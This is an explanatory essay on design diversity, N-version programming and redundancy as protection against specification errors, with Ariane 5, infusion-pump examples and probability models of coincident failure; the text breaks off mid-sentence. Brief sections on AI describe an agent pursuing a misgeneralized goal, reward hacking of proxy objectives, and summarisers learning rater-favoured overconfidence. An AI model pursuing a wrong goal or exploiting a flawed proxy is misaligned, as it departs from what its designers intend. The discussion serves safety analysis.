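# Design diversity and redundancy as protection against specification errors in AI systems

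## Specification errors, redundancy and diversity

Design diversity is a way of protecting a system against mistakes in its own design. Several teams build the same system separately, each in its own way, and another component compares their outputs. Engineers use it in aircraft and railway signalling, where one programming mistake could kill people. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, was probably the first person to recommend using two computers for one calculation, though by "computers" he meant people who did calculations.

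Some writers now propose protecting AI systems in the same way, by running several differently built models and letting the majority decide. If one team makes a mistake, the work of the other teams can expose it. It is less clear how their work helps when the mistake is in the instructions that every team received. For AI systems, those instructions include the training objective.

### Specification and intended behaviour

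A specification is whatever a system's builders are given to define what the system should do. For a conventional program it is usually a requirements document. For an AI system it may be a reward function (a formula that scores what the system does), examples that people have rated, written principles, or a suite of tests that grades the system's work. The intended behaviour is what the people commissioning the system want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Any difference between the specification and the intended behaviour is a specification error.

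In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined a system's function as what people intend it to do, and its functional specification as a description of that function. They judge failure against the function, so a system can fail either by departing from its specification or by following one that describes the function badly. Failures of the second kind can be "subjective and disputable", and people may recognise one only afterwards, from its consequences.

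Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, make a similar distinction for AI. According to Analytics India Magazine, they separate the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the blueprint for building the system) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves). A gap between the ideal and design specifications is a specification error, while a gap between the design and revealed specifications is a fault in the building or training.

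### Why copies are not enough

Redundancy means having more components than the job needs, so that some may fail without the whole failing. Its simplest form is copying. Suppose that a hardware unit fails on a given occasion with probability *p*, that three identical units run side by side, and that the system acts on whatever at least two of them output. If the units fail independently of one another, the probability that two or more fail together is

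3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

With *p* at 1 in 100, the three units together fail about 3 times in 10,000, roughly thirty times less often than one unit. This calculation assumes that the units fail independently. Wear and stray radiation often affect one unit but not the others, which is why copying works well for hardware, although Littlewood and colleagues warn that complete independence rarely if ever occurs in practice.

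This arithmetic does not hold for design faults. When the input alone triggers a fault, the program will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Which inputs will arrive is uncertain, but every copy receives the same ones, so three copies fail together and the probability of failure stays at *p*. Copying can help when a fault also depends on the state of the machine. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies of the software loosely in step, which masked 82% of the failures that software caused, because many of those failures arose only in particular machine states that the two copies did not share.

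Europe's Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software to measure its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the standby unit shut down because a value related to horizontal velocity had exceeded a limit in its software. The active unit failed for the same reason 0.05 seconds later. Without guidance, the rocket swerved and broke up.

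*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Inquiry Board's report, attributed the loss of the rocket to "specification and design errors". The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which built up horizontal velocity five times more slowly, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification. The specification also required the processor to stop after any detected exception. That rule makes sense for random hardware failures, since a healthy backup can take over. The supplier followed the rule, and the Board criticised the programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures.

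Developers of AI products also use identical copies for redundancy. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, an entry in the design pattern catalogue of the Australian science agency CSIRO, gives the example of Tesla's driving computer, in which two AI chips decide by consensus. Comparing the chips' outputs can catch a broken chip, but if both chips run the same model and it misreads a road sign, their outputs will match and the comparison will miss the error.

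### Versions and adjudicators

Design diversity addresses this weakness by using redundant components that are built differently, so that they do not share design faults. Each separately built program or AI system is called a version. The teams building the versions usually work without direct contact. Their managers may let them choose their own methods and hope that people differ enough to avoid identical mistakes, or may require differences, for example by assigning different programming languages. The teams may all start from one specification, in which case they share any errors in it, or each may write its own formal specification from looser engineering requirements.

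The adjudicator is the rule or component that turns the outputs of several versions into one decision. In N-version programming it is a vote; in recovery blocks it is a test that a result must pass before the system uses it. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) points out that the specification common to all the versions must state when the adjudicator decides and on which data. So even a thoroughly diverse system normally relies on one shared specification.

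A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whatever the reason. If the failures share one cause, such as a mistaken requirement, it is a common-mode failure. Avižienis and colleagues observe that faults with a common cause generally produce errors that a detection mechanism cannot tell apart, whereas unrelated faults usually produce distinct errors. An adjudicator comparing three versions can therefore detect a problem when their wrong answers differ, but it cannot distinguish three identical wrong answers from three correct ones.

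### Three kinds of fault

A company might train an AI system to summarise reports, with instructions that clearly require every summary to give the project's total cost. If the finished system sometimes leaves the cost out, the specification is sound but the system departs from it.

When a conventional program departs from a sound specification, the cause is a coding mistake. An AI system can also depart from one by learning the wrong goal from correct training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe this as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that gave good results in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives an example from a video game. The agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin, which was exactly what the designers wanted. During training, collecting the coin was closely correlated with reaching the end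 of the level, and the agent learned to go there rather than to seek the coin.

The company's instructions are also an incomplete specification, because they contain no rule for a report whose own figures conflict. An accident report may give the number of injured as 40 on its first page and 46 in a table. One summariser might print 40, another 46, and a third both, without any of them breaking an instruction. An ambiguous specification has much the same effect, because its wording allows more than one reading.

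The company also pays people to rate sample summaries, and these raters favour a confident tone even where the source is uncertain. If a report finds that a treatment may reduce pain, they give a higher mark to a summary stating that it does. This specification is wrong rather than incomplete, because the raters clearly reward something the company does not want, and a summariser that learns to sound confident has followed the ratings correctly.

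Real raters show a similar weakness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write in either a cautious or an authoritative manner, on tasks that included summarising news articles. They then compared the errors that crowdworkers noticed with those they found themselves in a careful check of a subset. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive text. Their ratings of assertiveness also correlated with their ratings of overall quality, at 0.68. This correlation doesn't show which causes the other, since good answers may simply come across as more assertive, but the missed errors are harder to explain that way. The models are now old, but the finding is about the human judges.

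Writers on AI often use one term for both incomplete and wrong specifications. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses "goal misspecification" for any training objective that fails to capture its designers' intentions, and adds that the cause is often under-specification. The study of diversity needs separate terms, because versions can fill a gap in different ways but have no such freedom where the instruction is clear. The older literature comes closer to this by dividing specification faults into omissions and commissions. In Ariane 5, the missing trajectory was an omission and the rule to halt the processor was a commission. The faults can also occur together, as when a system generalises badly from an objective that was already mistaken.

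### Where the faults enter an AI system

Specification errors can enter through any of the forms that an AI system's specification takes. For the summariser they might look like this:

| Form of specification | Incomplete or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | No term for conflicting figures, so every way of handling them earns the same score | A term that pays for each definite statement |
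| Rated examples | No rated summary comes from a report with conflicting figures | Raters give confident summaries of unsure sources the higher mark |
| Written principles | "Be brief" and "be accurate", with no rule for a caveat that costs space | A principle against hedging words |
| Test suite used as grader | No test report contains conflicting figures | A test that rejects any summary containing "may" or "possibly" |

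A version can depart from a sound specification in any of these forms if it learns behaviour that scores well on the training cases but fails on others.

For reward functions there is a mathematical account of what it means to be wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward *R*, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy *R̃*, which the system optimises. Write *J*(π) for the true reward that a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) collects on average, and *J̃*(π) for the proxy reward it collects. The proxy is unhackable if a gain in proxy reward never brings a loss in true reward:

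if *J̃*(π′) > *J̃*(π), then *J*(π′) ≥ *J*(π), for every pair of policies π and π′.

Few proxies meet this condition. Across all policies, including those that choose at random, two rewards that rank the policies differently can meet it only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues show that keeping the reward narrow by leaving out some terms usually fails to make it safe. Their result concerns which policies exist, not whether training will find a harmful one.

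Gaps and contradictions are more visible in written principles. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated several hundred thousand requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will cut costs by 50%. They gave three language models the published principles of the AI company OpenAI and asked them to judge whether answers from OpenAI's own models complied. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and agreement was 0.42 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. The requests were deliberately awkward, so the figures are weak evidence about everyday use, but they show that even carefully drafted principles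 leave room for interpretation.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), citing work by Buyl and colleagues, notes that annotators and training algorithms must decide what to do when principles conflict or leave a case open, and that they have considerable discretion in doing so. An incomplete specification can therefore lead to definite ratings before any model learns from it.

### The argument for diversity

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, make the proposal in its engineering form. They borrow from Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods by which networked computers reach agreement even though some of them behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Withstanding *f* faulty members takes at least 3*f* + 1 members in all, so a system that must survive one faulty AI model needs four. They recommend models with different architectures, training data and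 suppliers, and they expect the majority to override a model that goes wrong. The guarantee holds as long as enough of the models are correct.

The forum post *Running many AI variants to find correct goal generalization* extends the idea from faulty models to badly worded goals. It describes a person who wants bowling balls cleared from a room and tells an AI to "remove all spherical objects". Of four slightly different variants, two propose removing only the balls, one the balls and the lamps, and one the balls and human heads. The proposal shared by two variants is the correct one. This untested thought experiment illustrates the hope that variants will agree when they understand what the person meant and differ from one another when they misunderstand.

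Put generally, the argument has three premises.

1. Separately built systems err on different inputs.
2. An error in the objective shows up differently in different systems.
3. The adjudicator can tell which output is right, or can put the question to someone who knows.

Premise 1 plays the same role here as independence does for hardware. Read strictly, it is a stronger condition, because if no two of three versions ever err on the same input, a majority vote is always right. On a milder reading, the versions fail independently, and the calculation is the same as for the three hardware units. With five such versions that each fail once in 100, the vote would fail about once in 100,000. If the versions fail on the same inputs, there is little to gain from adding more. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue more generally that layering safety techniques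 would provide no extra protection if all of them had exactly the same failure modes.

Premise 2 extends the argument from the builders' own mistakes to mistakes in the specification they received. For the conflicting figures, it requires summarisers to fill the gap in different ways. For the confident tone, it requires at least one summariser to keep the uncertainty expressed in the source even though its training rewarded leaving it out, which is an odder requirement.

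Premise 3 is necessary because a disagreement shows that at least one output differs from the intended behaviour, but not which one. Voting works if the right output is the most common one. Otherwise the adjudicator needs another test of correctness, or access to a person who knows what the company wants.

If all three premises hold, diversity protects against specification errors as well as builders' mistakes. A summariser that omits the total cost is outvoted by others that include it. For the accident report, one summary gives 40, another gives 46 and a third mentions both, and the adjudicator picks the one the company would have wanted or asks the company. A more cautious summary of the pain treatment replaces the overconfident one. The company gets the summaries it wanted even though the specification never described them correctly, and each disagreement leads it to a part of the specification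 that needs repair.

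## What fault-tolerance techniques do with a faulty requirement

A diverse system can correct a specification error only if it can detect a wrong output. The main fault-tolerance techniques do this with tests, votes or comparisons, which engineers usually derive from the same specification as the versions.

Suppose a hospital needs software to set the dose on an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The doctors want 1 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a limit of 100 mg. If the scale in the bed sends no weight, they want the pump to stop and call a nurse. The requirements document wrongly gives the limit as 200 mg and omits the rule for a missing weight. For a patient who weighs 120 kg, a program that follows the document gives 120 mg, which is 20 mg more than the doctors intended.

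### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell introduced recovery blocks in 1975, according to Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*. The technique has five steps:

1. The system saves its current state.
2. It runs the primary version.
3. An acceptance test checks the result.
4. If the result fails the test, the system rolls back to the saved state and runs an alternate, which is another version written for the same job.
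5. It repeats this until a result passes or no alternates remain, in which case the whole block has failed.

The specification affects both the versions and the acceptance test. For the pump, a simple test might accept any dose above zero and up to the documented limit of 200 mg. This catches many programming mistakes. If a misplaced decimal point makes the primary request 1,200 mg, the test rejects the dose and the alternate runs. But the test accepts 120 mg, the dose calculated from the faulty document. A stricter test that recalculated the dose from the document would also accept 120 mg, and it would reject 100 mg from an alternate whose author happened to know the right limit.

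When the weight is missing, the primary might reuse the last weight on record, 60 kg from the previous patient, and give 60 mg. The test's author could not have learned from the document that this is a mistake, so the dose passes. The system may have an alternate that would have stopped the pump, but it never runs, because alternates run only after a failed test.

*Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* distinguishes verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks that the product suits its intended use. An acceptance test written from the requirements document can only verify. A test based on another source, such as the hospital pharmacy's own dosing table, could catch the wrong limit. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) noted that nobody had yet established how the specification for the test should differ from the one for the alternates.

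Recovery blocks work against software faults in general. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 1985 evaluation in which professional programmers built a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines. Recovery blocks dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or about 74%. Ashmore and colleagues give no separate figure for faulty requirements.

### N-version programming

Algirdas Avizienis began work on N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1975. He and Chen defined it in 1977 as "the independent generation of *N* ≥ 2 functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification". They conjectured that independent programming would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two or more versions.

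All the versions run on the same input. At agreed cross-check points, a decision algorithm compares their results to find a consensus. At recovery points, the system can use the other versions to repair the internal state of one that has failed.

The common specification determines nearly all of this. Avizienis requires it to define the function, the cross-check and recovery points, the decision algorithm, how far two numbers may differ and still count as agreeing, and what the system should do if there is no consensus. The voter is generic and contains nothing specific to medicine or doses.

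Three versions of the pump software might respond to a missing weight in three different ways. One reuses the previous patient's weight and gives 60 mg, another uses a standard adult weight of 70 kg and gives 70 mg, and the third stops the pump. If the specification requires the system to stop when no two versions agree, the patient is safe, even though nobody wrote a rule for missing weights. But if two of the versions reuse the previous patient's weight, the majority vote selects 60 mg.

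The wrong limit produces no such disagreement, because all three versions give the heavier patient 120 mg. If one programmer knew the drug and used the right limit, the other two versions would outvote that one. The recovery mechanism might then change the correct version to match the others, since Avizienis warns that recovery goes wrong when a majority of versions share the same erroneous state.

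He also describes a mathematical model in which reliability depends strongly on a correlation factor. This factor is the conditional probability that a majority of versions, in N-version software, or an alternate and its test, in a recovery block, fail in a way that lets a faulty result through. If a document clearly asks for the wrong dose and every version follows it, a faulty result is certain. Ashmore and colleagues accordingly list an incorrect requirement as a problem that N-version programming cannot solve.

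### N self-checking programming

N self-checking programming combines features of the other two techniques. Powell and colleagues explain that it runs at least two self-checking components in parallel. Each component is either one version with an acceptance test or two versions whose results are compared. When a component fails its check, another takes over.

The Airbus A320's flight control computers work this way. Each has a control lane and a monitor lane, which run differently designed programs on the same inputs. If their results diverge, the computer cuts off its own output, and another computer takes over the aircraft's moving surfaces.

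The specification affects both the versions and whatever checks them. In a pump with two pairs of versions, a missing patient weight may cause the first pair to disagree, and the second pair then takes over. But if both versions in the first pair reuse the previous patient's weight, they agree on 60 mg and the pump delivers it. The second pair might have stopped the pump, but the system switches to it only when the first pair disagrees. The result can therefore depend on which pair is in control.

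The second version in a pair can compute the reverse of the first one's function, which for the pump means working back from the dose to the weight. This is a good way to catch an arithmetical mistake, but it doesn't catch the wrong limit, because a dose of 120 mg implies a weight of 120 kg, which is the patient's actual weight.

### Data diversity

Data diversity varies the input instead of the program. The system runs one program several times, or identical copies of it, on slightly different data. The idea is that the faults left in a well-tested program often depend on rare combinations of values, so a small change to the input may avoid triggering them. Powell and colleagues note that this costs less than writing several programs.

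Here both the single program and the decision about how far an input can change without changing its meaning depend on the specification. Ashmore and colleagues say that the allowable change can be difficult to determine in practice. They also point out that two working sensors measuring the same thing will seldom give very different readings, which limits the diversity available.

A small change in the recorded weight does not correct the wrong limit. At 119.9 kg and 120.1 kg, the program still gives almost 20 mg or slightly more than 20 mg too much. Data diversity can help when the weight is missing, because a second scale or a repeated reading may supply it before the program has to apply the absent rule. This works because the missing rule concerns a temporary condition. If the specification had no rule for children, changing a child's weight by 100 grams would still leave the program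 without a rule to apply.

### Back-to-back testing

In back-to-back testing, engineers run several versions on the same test inputs during development and investigate any differences in their outputs. They can then keep all the versions or put only one into service. The specification determines what the versions do, and engineers usually also use it to choose the test inputs.

This technique handles incomplete requirements better than voting in a working pump. If a test leaves out the weight and the versions respond differently, the engineers can ask the hospital what it wants and correct the document. They have time to find the right answer, while a voter has to act on the outputs it receives. They will still miss the gap if no test leaves out the weight, or if every version fills the gap in the same way. The wrong limit again causes no difference between the versions for the engineers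 to investigate.

### Isolated teams and shared corrections

Avizienis and his colleagues at UCLA tried to deal with specification errors through the way they organised the work. Avizienis called the common specification the "hard core" of the method. It should state completely and unambiguously what the program must do, but not advise how to do it, because such advice reduces diversity. He warned that inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions in the specification are likely to lead otherwise independent teams towards related faults. He also conjectured that, even with a flawed specification, diverse versions might produce different wrong results, which would let the voter detect the error.

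Avizienis's rules forbid the programming teams from communicating, because a casual conversation or a shared manual could carry one mistake into two versions, which he called a "fault leak". A coordinating team prepares and distributes the specification, and the programmers send all their questions to it in writing. It consults experts where necessary and replies either to the team that asked or to every team. It also stores the messages so that it can search them for a leak if two versions have related faults. Avizienis regarded such rules as part of the method, and he criticised the Knight–Leveson experiment, in which students wrote 27 programs to the same requirements, for not documenting them.

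A programmer working on the pump might ask what to do when the scale sends no weight. The coordinators check with the hospital and tell all the teams that their programs should stop the pump and call a nurse. This process finds gaps and contradictions well, since several teams read the document closely and any one of them may ask. The wrong limit is much less likely to prompt a question, because "No more than 200 mg" is clear and a programmer would have to know something about the drug to doubt it.

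Every version also receives the same correction. If the coordinators answer without consulting the hospital and tell the teams to use the last weight on record, all the versions will do so and the voter will accept their output. Without that answer, the teams might have made different choices and the voter might have detected the disagreement. Sending every team the same correction therefore removes a chance to detect the problem. It is usually still the better choice, because coordinators can ask people who know the answer, while programmers working alone would have to guess. But its value depends on the quality of the answer, which adding versions does not improve.

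For changes after the software enters service, Avizienis recommends revising and re-verifying the specification first, then having the separate teams rebuild their versions from it.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

Ariane 5 was lost after its two identical inertial reference systems shut down almost together. The failure involved an incomplete specification, wrong requirements and a poor programming decision, so it shows how much a differently programmed backup could have helped.

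The failure started in the alignment software, which works out before lift-off which way is down and which way is north, assuming that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, it kept running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, operators could then restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The requirement was over ten years old, and operators had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the project kept it for commonality, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board. The alignment software therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

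During that time it calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5's higher horizontal velocity made the value too large for the integer. An analysis during development had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error, and the programmers protected four. The project team left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

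The overflow raised an exception, which shut down the backup unit and then the active one. The rocket's main computer then had no working unit to switch to. It read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions, which threw the rocket off course.

A second team, working from the same specification, might have written backup software that saved the rocket, most likely by converting the horizontal bias differently. The specification did not tell programmers to leave this variable unprotected, so another team might have protected it or used a larger number format. The main computer would then have had a working unit to switch to. But the second team would probably have faced the same workload target, and the project partners had agreed at several contractual levels which variables to protect, so the team may not have been free to decide.

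Without Ariane 5's trajectory in the specification, a second team would have had to assume a range of velocities. A cautious team might have allowed for much higher values than Ariane 4 produced, while another might have relied on Ariane 4's record. Design diversity could have helped only if the two teams had assumed different ranges.

A second program written to the same specification would not have corrected the other two requirements. The specification clearly called for alignment to continue after lift-off and for the processor to stop after any exception, so the second program would have followed both requirements. It would have kept running only if its own alignment code raised no exception. The Board suggested that the units instead continue to supply their best estimate of the rocket's attitude, but that required a change to the specification.

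Testing a single version would have been cheaper and would have found the fault. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed it. Nobody ran one, mainly because the specification did not include the trajectory. The Board also found that the project had planned to include real units in its simulations of the complete flight, but reversed this decision in 1992 and used software substitutes.

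### How often requirements are at fault

These limits matter because many serious software faults originate in the requirements. A 1993 study by Robyn Lutz, summarised in acolyer (2017), *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined software errors found during the integration and testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. In 52% of the Voyager errors and 47% of the Galileo errors, the software performed a required function incorrectly. These faults, along with omitted operations and wrong limits, arose mainly because people had failed to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind.

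Diversity can help with some of these errors. When one programmer misunderstands a clear requirement, another team may understand it, and comparing their programs can expose the mistake. A missing requirement is harder, since teams may fill the gap differently or may all overlook it. The study covers errors that engineers found before launch on two projects, so it is weaker evidence about what causes accidents in service.

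Lutz found that faults at the interfaces between the software and the rest of the spacecraft came overwhelmingly from poor communication between development teams and others, often systems engineers, and recommended more informal communication between teams. N-version programming, by contrast, forbids contact between the teams writing the versions and requires them to send questions to the coordinators in a standard written form. These rules protect the teams' independence but may make it harder for them to discover that the specification is wrong.

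Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, claims that the software in almost all software-related aerospace accidents behaved as its designers intended, but that this behaviour was unsafe for the system as a whole (reported in tedunangst, 2017, *The role of software in spacecraft accidents*). She traces the errors to differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and to misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Leveson also found that several accident reports implicated the software without investigating its development, so the evidence for her claim is incomplete. Testing may also help explain the pattern, since tests based on the requirements remove many coding mistakes but leave the faulty requirements in place.

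Prokop's NASA study *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examined 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. Additional code could have prevented the problem in 40% of them. This category includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations. Only 16% of the incidents were conventional programming errors, and none came from a programming language, compiler or operating system. Using different languages and compilers may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

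These percentages depend heavily on how people classify the incidents. Prokop treats Ariane 5 as a conventional programming error with no missing code, although the Inquiry Board also blamed the specification. Prokop also doesn't think that all missing code points to a missing requirement. When F-22 fighters had software trouble at the international date line in 2007, a realistic test might have been a better way to find the problem than a requirement to consider the date line. The evidence supports Leveson's view that requirements are a major source of serious failures, but it is hard to establish that they account for "almost all" of them.

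### Why aircraft and railways still use diverse software

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, describes diverse software as a technique that may avoid "some sources of common errors" (quoted in NASA, 2022). Ashmore and colleagues add that, according to the standard, any work completed before the versions diverge can still introduce common errors. Developers usually cannot measure how different the versions are, so they normally treat diversity as protection beyond the standard's other requirements.

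Powell and colleagues defend diversity on similar grounds. Careful design and testing cannot guarantee that a complex system has no faults, so where a failure could kill people, it is reasonable to assume that some remain and prepare for them. At Rome's Termini station, three computers therefore vote on the safe operation of signals and switches, running software that separate teams wrote in different programming languages. The A320 controls its pitch with two types of computer, which come from different manufacturers and run four different programs between them. The pilots also have a limited manual backup.

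This defence is sound for programming faults, but it does not address Leveson's argument about requirements. Powell and colleagues report that, for one fault-tolerant system in real use, diversity added between 42% and 71% to the cost of the work from functional specification to system testing. This excludes the requirements phase, because the developers carried that out only once for the whole system. Prokop recommends that projects using dissimilar software start from different requirements and keep the versions independent through testing.

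According to NASA, spacecraft designers more often run one main program on several computers. NASA's rules call for crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one software error and to let people override the automation. Aircraft also rely on backups that work by other means. When a China Airlines Airbus A330 landed in Taipei in 2020, its three primary flight control computers failed at almost the same time, although the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights with no similar failure reported. The pilots lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. They used the manual brakes and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

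## Why separately built versions fail together

Two failures are statistically independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. If two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and do so independently, they fail together on 1 input in a million. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) reports that some early supporters of design diversity claimed separate development would produce this result.

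The claim was attractive because showing that one program is very reliable takes a lot of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a program must handle about 4,600 test inputs without a failure before an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000. By the same method, showing 1 in a million would take about 4.6 million inputs. If failures were independent, engineers could test two versions to the lower standard and multiply their failure rates.

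But two teams that have no contact can still write programs that tend to fail on the same inputs.

### Some inputs are harder than others

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why separately built versions fail together. They modelled the writing of a program as a random draw from all the programs that a team might have written for the job. The development process makes some of these programs more likely than others. For each input *x*, the difficulty function θ(*x*) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on *x*.

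Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. The development process produces programs 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Only programs 2 and 3 fail on input 3, so its difficulty, the probability that the process produces a program that fails on it, is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

| Input | Share of all inputs | Programs that fail on it | Difficulty θ |
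|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | None | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2 and 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 4 | 0.3 |

The probability that one program fails on a random input is the average difficulty, E[θ], which gives more weight to common inputs. Here it is 0.58%.

Now suppose that two teams each draw a program independently. On a particular input *x*, each program fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs gives the Eckhardt–Lee result:

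P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the probability of joint failure if versions fail independently. Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty, measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It is positive unless every input is equally difficult. So whenever some inputs are harder than others, versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

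In the example, if the two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.0034% of inputs. The actual figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. When one program fails, the other has about a 64% chance of failing too, because the input is probably a hard one.

A second version is still useful if the system needs only one correct version, as in some reactor protection systems, where either of two channels can shut the reactor down. A two-version system of this kind would fail on 0.37% of inputs, compared with 0.58% for one program. A majority vote among three versions would do worse than one program, failing on about 0.63%. This is because most of the failures occur on inputs 3 and 4, where more than half of the programs a team might write are wrong, which makes a majority vote more likely to fail than a single program.

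The derivation assumes that the versions receive the same input and that each program either always fails on it or never does. It also assumes that the teams draw independently from the same set of possible programs. The result is an average, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Engineers can seldom use it to predict the reliability of a real system, because estimating θ would require many versions of the same program.

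The teams can have much in common without violating the independence assumption. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, give the example of programmers who attended similar schools and use the same reference books. Their shared blind spots raise θ on certain inputs, even if the teams never influence each other during the project. The same reasoning applies to AI systems if each training run counts as a draw.

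### Using two development methods

The Eckhardt–Lee model gives both teams the same difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Method A has difficulty function θA and method B has θB. If the teams still work independently, both versions fail on input *x* with probability θA(*x*)θB(*x*). The average over all inputs is

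P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When the two difficulty functions are identical, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

Suppose half of a program's inputs concern children and half concern adults. Method A has a difficulty of 0.02 for children and zero for adults, while method B has the reverse. A version built by either method fails on 1% of inputs. Two versions built by method A fail together on 0.02% of inputs, twice the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. A version built by method A and one built by method B never fail together, because no input is difficult for both methods.

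Even without a negative covariance, there is a case for mixing methods. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative,

E[θAθB] ≤ ½(E[θA²] + E[θB²]).

A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If a manager has no reason to prefer one of those pairs, mixing is the better choice. But if method B is much worse, two versions built by method A may be safer than a mixed pair.

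Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also warned that the advantage of mixing methods does not always hold under majority voting. For example, suppose there are three kinds of difficult input, each making up 1% of inputs. Method A always fails on kinds 1 and 2, method B on kinds 2 and 3, and method C on kinds 1 and 3, so each method fails on 2% of inputs. If all three versions are built by the same method, a majority also fails on 2%. If one version is built by each method, a majority fails on all three kinds, or 3%.

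### When the specification is wrong

These models can include specification errors if failure means departing from the intended behaviour rather than from the written specification. Any version of the infusion pump software that follows the mistaken 200 mg limit, instead of the 100 mg the doctors want, then fails for every patient over 100 kg, so θ = 1 for those patients.

Suppose the specification is wrong for 1% of patients. For the rest it is right, and a version fails only through a coding mistake, with probability θ = 0.001.

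| | Calculation | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 | about 1.1% |
| Two versions fail together | 0.01 × 1² + 0.99 × 0.001² | about 1.0% |
| Prediction from independence for two versions | 0.01099² | about 0.012% |

The second version removes almost all the failures caused by coding mistakes but none of those caused by the wrong limit, so the two versions fail together about 83 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Majority voting doesn't remove the failures caused by the wrong limit either, so it still fails on at least 1% of inputs, whether it uses three versions or 101.

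Using different methods does not change this. Suppose methods A and B never lead to coding failures on the same input, the best possible outcome in the Littlewood–Miller model. θA and θB are both still 1 for the heavier patients, so the versions fail together on exactly 1% of inputs. In general, if a specification is wrong on a share *w* of inputs and every version follows it, no choice of methods can bring the probability of joint failure below *w*.

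This limit depends on every version following the document. Perhaps 5% of possible versions would use the right dose limit because their programmers know the drug. Then θ for the heavier patients falls to 0.95, and two versions both give the wrong dose about 90% of the time. But a majority vote of three versions is wrong 99.3% of the time, because the vote usually discards the rare correct answer.

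### When the specification is ambiguous

If the specification is incomplete or ambiguous, versions may interpret it differently, so θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The pump's document has no rule for a missing weight, and the doctors want the pump to stop. Suppose that 30% of possible versions reuse the previous patient's weight and the other 70% stop the pump. For this input θ = 0.3, and a majority of three is wrong with probability

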